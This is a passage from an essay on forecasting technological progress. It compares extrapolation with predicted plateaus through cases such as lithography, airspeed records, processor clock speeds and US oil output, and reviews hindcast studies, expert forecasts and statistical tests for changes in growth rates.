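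At the time of Henderson's paper, experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns. At the industry's pace, that implied a successor in leading-edge production within three or four years. Griff Resor, writing later in a trade magazine, describes a roadmap in which optical lithography would end after 0.13 microns, and adds that the roadmap "didn't last long". SemiWiki reports that the method eventually reached the 14-nanometre generation of chips (0.014 microns, although the name is partly marketing). Around 2019, chipmakers began volume production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 0.0135 microns, about two decades after the experts of 1994 had expected a successor.

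The formula was sound. A careful forecaster could have asked who might change each term, and would have found that only the wavelength looked hard to alter. It was probably impossible to say in 1977 how far lenses or resists would improve, so the forecast should have been a range. With a numerical aperture between 0.167 and 0.5 and k between 0.5 and 1, the limit at the shorter wavelength is between 0.24 and 1.44 microns. That is a factor of six, or more than two halvings of feature size.

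Henderson also points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, analysts would have explained the change by the Rayleigh criterion, and the limit would have looked like a law of nature. As with disk drives, belief in the limit could have caused the plateau by moving money elsewhere.

### Airspeed records

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) certifies aviation records. The table lists five holders of the official speed record.

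| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 3,530 |

Between 1945 and 1965 the air speed record grew by about 6.5% a year. It then rose by only 6% over the next eleven years and has not risen since. This Day in Aviation (2023) gives the 1965 record as 2,070.1 miles an hour (about 3,330 km/h). The trend was then as steep as ever, with no sign that it would soon end. Had it continued, the record would have reached about 6,800 km/h in 1976 and about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, before 2000.

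Few engineers expected that, but many expected much faster travel. In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop an airliner that would cruise at about 2.7 times the speed of sound. Congress ended the funding in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor.

FAI's official entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the 1976 flight under turbojets. Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the halt to the limits of the ramjet, an engine that has no compressor and uses its forward speed to compress incoming air. The mistake is understandable, since at top speed the SR-71's engines sent much of their air around the core and burned fuel in that air further back, somewhat as a ramjet does.

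A larger problem for Alexander's account is that aircraft had already flown twice as fast. In 1967 the American X-15, a piloted rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h. It does not appear in this series because the official category is for aeroplanes that take off from the ground, and a bomber carried the X-15 aloft and released it. The figure of 3,500 km/h is therefore close to the limit for only one kind of aircraft.

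Physics still explains much of the stall, because heat and drag make each increase in speed more expensive than the last. Air that piles up against a fast aircraft gets hot. At the altitudes where these aircraft fly, its temperature is roughly

T = 217 × (1 + 0.2 M²) kelvin

where M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. That is about 117°C at Mach 2, 420°C at Mach 3.3 (the record) and 1,500°C at Mach 6. Aluminium loses its strength well below the second of these temperatures, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium, and the aircraft's manual set a limit of 427°C for air entering the engines. Drag also matters. If the air is equally dense and the aircraft's shape equally efficient, the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube of speed, so flying twice as fast takes eight times the power.

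A faster jet is still possible, but someone would have to want one enough to pay for new materials and engines. By the 1970s satellites could photograph enemy territory and missiles could deliver warheads, which removed two of the main military reasons for flying faster. Airlines cared more about saving fuel than about speed.

Demand affected even the timing of the records. According to Woolen's Air Force article *Mission Possible*, officials decided to make the 1976 attempt as a celebration of the country's bicentennial. The crew reached 2,193 miles an hour, 7 short of their goal (FAI, 2016). The SR-71 had first flown in 1964, so the record's date is weak evidence of when engineers became able to reach that speed. Jumps and flat stretches in such a series may show only when somebody paid for an attempt. The FAI now lists the 1976 record as "retired by changes of the sporting code", so its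 category has changed too.

A careful forecaster in 1965 could have calculated the heat and seen that the next doubling would cost far more than the last, but would have had more trouble predicting how soon buyers would lose interest.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. For about three decades, engineers raised it by shrinking transistors, following rules named after Robert Dennard of IBM. In each generation, which lasted two or three years, they reduced every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by about 30%. The transistor could then switch about 43% more often. The power it used is

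power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance, the charge a component holds per volt, also fell by 30%. Each transistor therefore used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 times as much power as before, or about half. Since it also took up half the area, a square millimetre of chip gave off the same amount of heat, so under Dennard scaling chips could get faster without getting hotter.

Designers pushed further than the rules allowed. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, found that the clock speed of Intel's processors had doubled every generation, partly because each cycle did less work. Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, then asked what would happen if all the current trends continued. Chip area was growing by about 25% a generation and the capacitance in each unit of area by 30% to 35%. Even with the voltage still falling by 30%, each generation would use

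1.25 × 1.33 × 0.7² × 2 ≈ 1.6

times as much power as the last. Six generations would multiply power by about 19. Borkar's own projection was that a chip's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate.

In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, also of Intel, repeated the warning in a conference speech. He said in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) that the projected power levels meant "business as usual" would not work. Yet he ended by predicting that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second). He may have been wary of repeating an earlier underestimate. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data and forecast that the processor of 2000 would run at just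 over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the forecast speed.

This time extrapolation gave too high a forecast. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that Intel, whose fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz, had abandoned a planned 4 GHz Pentium. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* reports that Intel's standard clock speed first reached 4.0 GHz with a chip of June 2014. Clock speed had risen by 11% in a decade. If it had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached 115 GHz.

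*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) gives two physical causes for the limit. Engineers had difficulty reducing the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Borkar had foreseen part of the problem. Lower voltages require transistors that switch on more easily, and these leak more current when off. He expected this leakage to grow fivefold each generation for a transistor of a given width.

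Transistor counts, however, kept rising. Intel sold a processor with more than a billion transistors well before 2010, so Gelsinger was right about the count, but his forecast for clock speed was at least five times too high. Smaller transistors were still cheaper and still let designers fit more functions onto a chip, though they could not switch much faster without overheating. Designers used the extra transistors for larger memories and for several processor cores on one chip, which Gelsinger had recommended in the same paper. Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core, but only on tasks that programmers can divide between them.

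This case gave the clearest warning of the five. Borkar extended several trends together and found that they implied an impossible amount of heat. He did not fit a ceiling to clock speed, which showed no slowdown in 1999. Extending the trends together shows that at least one must break, but not which one. Borkar proposed limiting chip size to keep power down, but the industry mostly gave up on faster clocks instead.

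### United States oil output

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would soon peak. He reasoned in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) that output starts at zero and must return to zero once the oil is gone. On a chart of annual output, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced. If that total is 150 billion barrels, and producers have already extracted more than 50 billion, the area under the rest of the curve must be less than 100 billion. Hubbert drew the rest of the curve by hand and got a peak around 1965. To allow for a larger total, he also tried 200 billion barrels, which delayed the peak only until about 1970.

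Hubbert estimated the date of the peak from the size of the oil stock, which geologists had assessed independently of the production curve. A logistic curve gives almost the same dates as the curves he drew by hand. If Q is the oil produced so far and K is the eventual total, the logistic formula for annual output is r·Q·(1 − Q/K). At the start of 1956, Q was 52.5 billion barrels, and output in the previous year was 2.42 billion. For any assumed K, these figures determine r and therefore the date of the peak.

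| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Who suggested it | Peak year | Peak output (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert's main estimate | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | Hubbert's higher estimate | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | Department of the Interior, 1956 | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 590 | Geological Survey, early 1960s | 2001 | 7.5 |

The higher totals come from Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, and from Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. Hubbert noted that a modest error in the total hardly matters, but his contemporaries' estimates differed by a factor of four. Past output could not show which estimate was right. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s model* fitted curves of this type with totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels, and the share of the variation they explained fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%. Pearl and Reed had the same problem with the American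 population.

Output did peak in 1970. Hubbert's main estimate had failed by then, since production rose 23% between 1965 and 1970, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2011*. The forecast that made him famous was his fallback, and it was more accurate about the date than the amount. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts the forecast peak at 3 billion barrels a year and the actual one at 3.5 billion. The later decline was also much slower than he expected. Output in 2000 was 2.3 times what his curve implied, according to a calculation in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*.

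Still, a 1956 forecast that extended the growth of the previous decades would have been far worse. Deming puts annual output in 2008 at 1.8 billion barrels, about half the 1970 level.

The trend reversed when drillers learned to bore sideways through dense rock such as shale and crack it with high-pressure water, which released oil that had been too expensive to extract. By Deming's figures, output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, above the old peak, and the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts output at a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, 42% above the 1970 level, and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

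Hubbert's method gave roughly the right date fourteen years ahead and the right direction for almost four decades after that. Deming, who thinks Hubbert's politics coloured his science, argues that a forecast from a single curve had little or no predictive value, which seems too harsh. But Hubbert treated the total amount of recoverable oil as if it depended only on geology. It also depended on technology, because he had defined his reserves as oil that producers could extract with the methods then in use.

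Hubbert's own paper included a counterexample from Illinois. Geologists using surface rocks to search for oil there had found most of what they could within about five years of 1905, and production then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore with the seismograph, which maps buried rock from the echoes of small explosions. Production peaked again in 1940, at about four times the first peak by Deming's reckoning. Hubbert explained this and expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he thought that for the whole country better methods would mainly slow the decline after the peak.

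He also knew that American shale contained about 1,000 billion barrels of oil, which he counted separately. But he meant a different resource, a rock that releases oil only when heated. Almost nobody in 1956 could have described the technique that would reverse the decline. But a careful forecaster could have learned from Illinois that a new method might arrive, and trusted the curve less with each decade it extended into the future.

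### The cases compared

| Case and metric | Type of limit | Was it knowable? | Which stance erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power: capacity added each year | Assumed limit on the market and on policy | There was no good evidence of a limit nearby | Saturation |
| Optical lithography: smallest feature | Physical formula with changeable terms | The formula was known, but not how far its terms would move | Saturation |
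| Airspeed: official record | Rising cost from heat and drag, and weak demand | The cost was, the loss of demand less so | Extrapolation |
| Processors: clock speed | Heat and leaking current | Yes, about five years ahead | Extrapolation |
| US oil: annual output | Oil extractable with existing methods | Roughly for existing methods, not for later ones | Extrapolation before 1970, saturation after 2008 |

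The cases split almost evenly between the two stances, but they don't show how often each is right, because people retell these stories when the outcome embarrassed somebody. Alexander chose solar power and the United Nations' fertility projections because forecasters had called a plateau too early. Suppose that 80 of 100 predicted plateaus arrive on time, and that writers retell 2% of the successes and 20% of the failures. About 70% of the retold stories would then be about failures, although most of the predictions were right. To find the real rate, a researcher has to choose the technologies before looking at how their forecasts turned out.

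## How the two stances score across many technologies

Several groups of researchers have come close to doing this. They collected all the cost records they could find, whatever the outcome, and ran hindcasts on them. They mostly measured progress by falling costs, because an inflation-adjusted price per unit exists for products as different as beer and memory chips.

### Progress with time or with production

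In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. Each record had to cover at least ten years without a gap, and the longest covered 39. For each past year, they fitted six rules to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with later costs.

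One rule was the generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. This is the extrapolation stance applied to cost. Its main rival was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Cumulative production is the number of units ever made, B is a constant, and w measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only how a fixed design becomes cheaper to manufacture. Later researchers applied his law to products whose designs keep changing.

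The two laws usually give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then under Wright's law cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), so it falls exponentially at the rate wg. Sahal made this argument in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it. In almost every one of their cases, production grew roughly exponentially, and the measured values of w were close to those that Sahal's formula predicts.

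Solar panels illustrate when Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of solar production at roughly three years, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Together these figures imply that the price falls by about a quarter with each doubling of production. If annual production then stopped growing, Moore's law would still predict a price fall of about 70% over the next 12 years. Wright's law would predict a fall of about 45%, and only about 20% over the 12 years after that, because each further doubling of cumulative production would take longer.

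Under Wright's law, performance improves more slowly once adoption levels off, even if performance has no ceiling. Woo and Magee found that improvement continued as sales to new households slowed, which is evidence against this. Nagy and colleagues' data on 62 technologies can't settle the question because they include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially.

Wright's law also requires a forecaster to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen from water. It finds that different defensible assumptions about how far learning spreads between regions and product types lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

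In the hindcasts, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's and Moore's laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

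None of these rules includes a limit on improvement, so the test compared only versions of extrapolation. Learning about saturation from such data requires checking whether costs later fell more slowly than forecast.

### How quickly the forecast range widens

Farmer and Lafond ran that check using a simpler model, a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and is negative when costs are falling. The shocks are random, with typical size σ. To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and project that rate forward from the latest cost.

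In this model, a bad year permanently raises the path of future costs. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a line through each technology's cost record and expected the cost to return to it. Solar prices had recently risen above that line, so the solar forecast dropped sharply in its first year. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest cost were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. The level of cost therefore shows little tendency to return to an old trend line, whether or not its rate of decline changes.

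Forecasts go wrong in this model because shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. For a horizon of τ years, the variance of the error is approximately

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks, and the second arises because the forecaster multiplies any error in the estimated drift by τ. The terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that point the range widens almost in proportion to the horizon.

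For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond give a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013, a drift of −0.10, a σ of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so it runs from the central forecast divided by 2.9 to the central forecast multiplied by 2.9. The table shows this factor for several horizons, and how it differs if the forecaster has only five yearly changes or if good years tend to follow good years.

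| Years ahead | Central forecast per watt | Factor with 33 yearly changes | Factor with 5 yearly changes | Factor with 33 changes and correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | $0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | $0.30 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 | $0.11 | 5.3 | 19 | 9.6 |

The column for five changes is too optimistic, since it assumes that the forecaster somehow knows σ.

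The last column is the most realistic for solar power. Across all the technologies, squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond could explain the excess by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years are positively correlated. This correlation is a weak form of what investors call momentum. It may come partly from averaging prices over each year, and allowing for it made the forecasts only a few percent more accurate.

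Assuming correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond gave solar modules a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. The same figures imply roughly a one-in-four chance that prices would fall at less than half their historical rate over ten years. An extrapolation with a realistic range of outcomes therefore allows for a serious slowdown.

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that σ is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a technology's cost has been halving every 1.4 years, its rate is 0.5 and its σ is about 0.4. Based on five yearly changes, the central forecast is that it will become about 150 times cheaper in ten years, with a 95% range from 2 to about 11,000 times cheaper.

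### Whether costs fell more slowly than forecast

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some technologies were approaching limits.

The long-range evidence is thin, however. In Farmer and Lafond's table of record lengths, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast. American milk production, with 79 years of data, supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not change their results qualitatively, but the 20-year results still come from only nine technologies.

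Most of the 53 technologies also improved slowly. Costs fell by more than 12% a year for only five of them: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The set therefore includes very few precedents for forecasting a technology that improves at 50% a year.

An average error of zero also doesn't establish that each technology's recent rate is the best forecast. The fastest improvers may slow while the slowest speed up, and the errors then cancel. This is the regression to the mean that Pritchett and Summers measured for countries with b, the share of an unusual growth rate that persists. If shocks are independent and true rates within a group have a variance of V, the best value is

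b = V/(V + σ²/m)

For the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's table, σ is typically about 0.07, and the true rates have a standard deviation of very roughly 0.02. That makes b about 0.3 with five yearly changes and 0.6 with sixteen. The 0.3 happens to match the figure for national economies, but here it is low only because five years are too few to measure a rate well. Early in a technology's life, a forecaster should therefore move its measured rate a long way towards that of similar technologies, even when there is no sign of a limit.

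Farmer and Lafond's tests support using long records. Their forecast errors shrank as they increased the number of yearly changes from 4 to 16, about as much as one would expect if each technology had a constant underlying rate. This favours extrapolating the long-run rate and is a reason to distrust forecasts that extend a burst from the last two or three years.

### Exponentials against S-curves

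Sood and colleagues compared exponentials with S-curves across 25 technologies. The two were almost equally accurate overall when the models could use information beyond past performance. In that version of the test, the exponential had the smaller error for 12 technologies and the logistic for ten, with three ties. The exponential did better for all four kinds of printer and for four of the five kinds of lamp, while the logistic did better for three of the five kinds of display. Neither was often the best of the eight models compared. The exponential had the lowest error for one technology, the logistic for five, and the Step And Wait model, which expects jumps separated by pauses, for ten.

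All these forecasts covered only the five years from 2005 to 2009, so an unusual period in electronics could have affected many of them at once. Over so short a time, an exponential and a logistic curve often differ too little to show clearly which one forecasts better.

Two of the study's results match the cost hindcasts. The models generally did better when Sood and colleagues made each curve start from the latest measurement. They also did better when the researchers fitted all the technologies together, so that each estimate drew on the others, rather than separately.

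Forecasters of adoption can assume an S-curve more safely, so they mostly argue about its shape. *Forecasting with growth-curves* (Meade and Islam, 1995) compared 17 growth curves on 25 series for telephone ownership in 15 countries, judging them by their errors over the last 10 or 11 years of data. *Technological forecasting* (Meade and Islam, 1998) counted 29 models recommended in the literature and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point.

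With so many candidate curves, several will usually fit the same early data. A presentation by Meade, published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, compares a combined forecast for American cable television with the forecast from the best-fitting curve. Averaging several plausible curves protects against choosing one that fits well by luck, but it doesn't help if they all assume too small a market.

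### Experts and cost floors

Many people who need a technology forecast ask experts instead of fitting a curve. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies by comparing earlier forecasts with costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to include those costs. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

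Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The experts' errors fit the complaint that forecasters call plateaus too early, but the extrapolations also predicted too little improvement. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the misses share a cause and count as far fewer than six independent failures. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' warning that they studied one particular period and a set of correlated technologies.

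Experts may also hold back for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. But experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Both errors show overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often.

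Energy modellers can assume saturation more directly by setting a cost floor, the counterpart of a performance ceiling, below which a technology's cost cannot fall. Suppose a cost of 100 is falling by 10% a year and the floor is 40. The modelled cost stops falling after about nine years, and by year 15 it is nearly twice the extrapolated cost of 21.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that most models of energy and the economy had overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how quickly it would spread. Floors set too high could explain this error, but so could learning rates set too low. Some floors may be real. Gambhir thinks falling prices could hit them, and Quartz notes that solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material, had become much more expensive.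 But the price of a material can fall again, and engineers can learn to use less of it. A modeller who sets a floor should be able to name the cost that creates it and explain why nobody can reduce it.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a newer hindcast, a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's components are and how much each project must customise them. A model then projected the technology's cost using a range of learning rates from the records of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Three technologies are a small test, and all three were already well known by 2024. But the method gives forecasters a way to choose a comparison group before a technology has much of a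 record.

### Missing failures and the wrong kind of data

These studies are not fully independent. Farmer and Lafond used data very similar to those of Nagy and colleagues, and Farmer also worked on the study by Way and colleagues.

The databases are probably also biased towards extrapolation. A technology that improves for four years and then disappears never has the ten years of data that Nagy and colleagues required. They also report that annual production rarely fell much in their records, so declining technologies were scarce.

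Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable because they were studying technologies that improve, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They were therefore more likely to remove a technology that improved at first and then stalled.

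Suppose, for illustration, that 100 technologies improve by 10% a year for five years, after which 60 continue at that rate and 40 stop. If a database includes 55 of the first group but only 10 of the second, the average later rate is 8.5% in the database but 6% across all 100 technologies. Nobody knows the real proportions, but this bias makes later improvement look faster than it was, so the small shortfall that Farmer and Lafond found beyond 11 years is probably an underestimate.

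A method's good record in forecasting cost is also little evidence that it can forecast adoption. As a rough exercise, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy in the same way and got 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario, favourable to renewables, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The agency's scenario may well be too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

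## How to tell which phase a technology is in

Hindcasts show how technologies behave on average, but a forecaster usually has to judge a single technology. Past performance alone rarely reveals a ceiling, so the forecaster also has to ask how close the technology is to physical limits, how long its inputs can keep growing, what could replace the current method, and whether buyers still want more improvement. Statisticians have studied changes in the growth rate in depth, but the evidence on the other signs comes mostly from individual cases.

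### A measure that can keep rising

All these checks depend on what the forecaster measures. A good measure has no built-in maximum and rises when the technology becomes more useful. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the measures used in 30 long performance records. The measure for passenger aircraft is the number of passengers multiplied by speed, which grew about 12% a year between 1926 and 1975. The official airspeed record barely rose after 1965, but airlines could still carry more people per flight.

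A poor measure can show a slowdown that didn't happen. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) compared the official American price index for microprocessors with one that adjusts for performance. Between 2008 and 2013 the official index fell by 8% a year and theirs by 43%. Over five years, those rates amount to total falls of about a third and 94%. The official method tracks the price of each chip model over time. Byrne and colleagues think it went wrong because Intel began to hold the prices of its older chips much steadier. Buyers could get a faster chip for the same money, but the official index largely missed that gain.

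Forecasters can get the conclusion they want by choosing a measure that supports it. For example, they could cite clock speed to argue that processors stalled after 2004, or transistor counts to argue that they kept improving. It helps to pick the measure before looking at the latest data, and to explain what users gain when that measure doubles.

### Doublings left before a physical limit

If physicists can calculate a limit, the forecaster can express the remaining room in doublings:

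doublings left = log₂(limit ÷ current level)

Lamp efficiency, for example, is measured in lumens of visible light per watt of electricity. The maximum is 683 lumens per watt for pure green light, but roughly 350 for white light that shows colours well. The most efficient household LED bulbs produce about 210, so they have about 0.7 doublings left (log₂(350 ÷ 210)). An old incandescent bulb, at about 13 lumens per watt, was nearly five doublings below the same white-light limit.

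On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is still 94% of its original value four doublings below the limit, and 75% two doublings below. A forecaster who has calculated the limit can therefore predict the slowdown while the curve still looks straight on a log scale.

This sign gave processor designers about five years' warning, but it misled the lithography experts whom Henderson studied, because they treated terms that could change as fixed. A forecaster can correct for this by calculating the limit twice, once with today's value for each term and once with the best value anyone could plausibly achieve. For lithography, the two limits would have been about 2.6 doublings apart, too far to predict precisely when progress would slow.

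A limit also applies only to the measure it was calculated for. LED makers cannot double efficiency again, but they can put more power into each lamp. Light per lamp grew about 36% a year from 1972 to 2009, according to Triulzi and Magee's data.

### When the inputs run out

Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in chips required ever more researchers. A forecaster using this finding has to estimate how fast the inputs are growing and how large they could become.

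Suppose a field spends $200 million a year on research, that spending grows by 25% a year, and sales could support at most $2 billion a year. Spending will reach that maximum in ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25, or about ten years. If the real maximum is $4 billion, it will take about 13 years, so even a twofold error in the maximum moves the date by only about three years. If spending then grows by just 5% a year, and improvements keep getting harder at the same pace as before, the technology's growth rate should eventually fall to about a fifth of its old value.

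Without such a date, rising research effort is a poor warning, because Moore's law continued for decades while the effort behind it rose. The calculation can also go wrong when a field benefits from research that others pay for. For instance, solar panel makers used methods and materials developed by the chip industry, so their own budgets covered only part of the research behind their progress.

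### Testing whether the growth rate has changed

An exponential curve can fit the data well overall even after growth has started to slow. In the invented series with a ceiling of 1,000, measured without error every two years up to year 20, a straight line through the logarithms explains 99.6% of the variation, although the growth rate has already halved.

The residuals, the gaps between the readings and the line, are more informative. In this series the first reading is 12% below the line, the one in year 12 is 15% above it, and the last is 25% below it. Readings that lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle suggest that growth is slowing.

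A breakpoint test checks whether such a pattern is larger than chance would produce. If the forecaster has a date in mind, they fit one line to the whole record and then separate lines before and after the date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, k is the number of coefficients in each line (two, for its level and slope), and n is the number of readings. A large F means that splitting the record greatly improves the fit.

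The test assumes that the errors are independent. If costs follow a random walk, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, they will drift away from any fitted line and stay away from it for years, even when the underlying rate is constant. A forecaster should instead compare the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost before and after the date.

#### False alarms

Forecasters often don't know in advance when the trend might have changed, so they test every possible date and keep the most convincing one. This makes false alarms much more common. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the date is fixed beforehand, but roughly one time in three if the forecaster searches the middle 70% of a long record for the best date.

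The economist Donald Andrews worked out stricter thresholds for this kind of search. For a change in a single coefficient at the 1% level, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012) gives a threshold of 12.2, compared with the usual 6.6 for a known date. Even these thresholds are too lenient for short records. Hansen searched for a break in a model of quarterly American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011. By Andrews's thresholds, chance alone would produce a result that strong only 0.8% of the time, but Hansen's simulations based on the actual data raised the figure to 10.6%. That record had about 200 readings, and many technologies have fewer than 20.

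The search also works badly near the end of a record, where forecasters most need it, because too few readings follow the break. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of dates. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, tried a newer test that Andrews designed for recent breaks. He applied it to output per worker as Statistics Canada published it each quarter from 1990 to 2009, to see what an analyst would have concluded at the time.

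Most of the apparent breaks showed up during recessions, and they tended to vanish as new data arrived. One that appeared in 2001 was gone by early 2002. Once van Norden allowed for the number of dates he had tested, only two periods still showed significant evidence of a change. His simulations suggest that the test would detect a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points within five years only about half the time. Canadian productivity grew by 1.4% a year on average, so a change of that size would halve the growth rate or raise it by half.

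#### How long recognition takes

McCririck and Rees (2016) estimate that the long-run growth rate of American total factor productivity, output relative to labour and capital combined, halved over 50 years. They think the change most probably happened in the early 1970s and find that it was hard to detect at the time. According to van Norden, Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, found no break in the early 1970s even with data up to 2001. Hansen did find one in the mid-1990s, when growth sped up, but he looked only at labour productivity in manufacturing.

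Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts that economists published during both episodes. The president's Council of Economic Advisers expected long-run growth of 2.8% a year in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. In the 1990s the council hardly changed its forecast until 1999, although growth had picked up around the middle of the decade. A simple rule reproduced the forecasts well:

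new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

After a sudden change in the true rate, this rule takes nearly six years to make half the adjustment. A forecaster who reacted faster would also react to more false alarms, so the rule isn't necessarily too slow. The best multiplier depends on how large the shifts in the trend are compared with the temporary fluctuations. If the two were equally large, Edge and colleagues' formula would give 0.62 instead of 0.115.

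Some economists are more optimistic about detecting changes early. *Tracking the slowdown* (2017) reports that its model of GDP growth could detect shifts in the long-run rate promptly and reliably with the data available at the time. But van Norden describes another model, by James Kahn and Robert Rich, whose results underwent large revisions. In September 2006 it put the chance that American productivity had been in a low-growth state early that year at well under 10%. By December 2008 the figure for the same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%.

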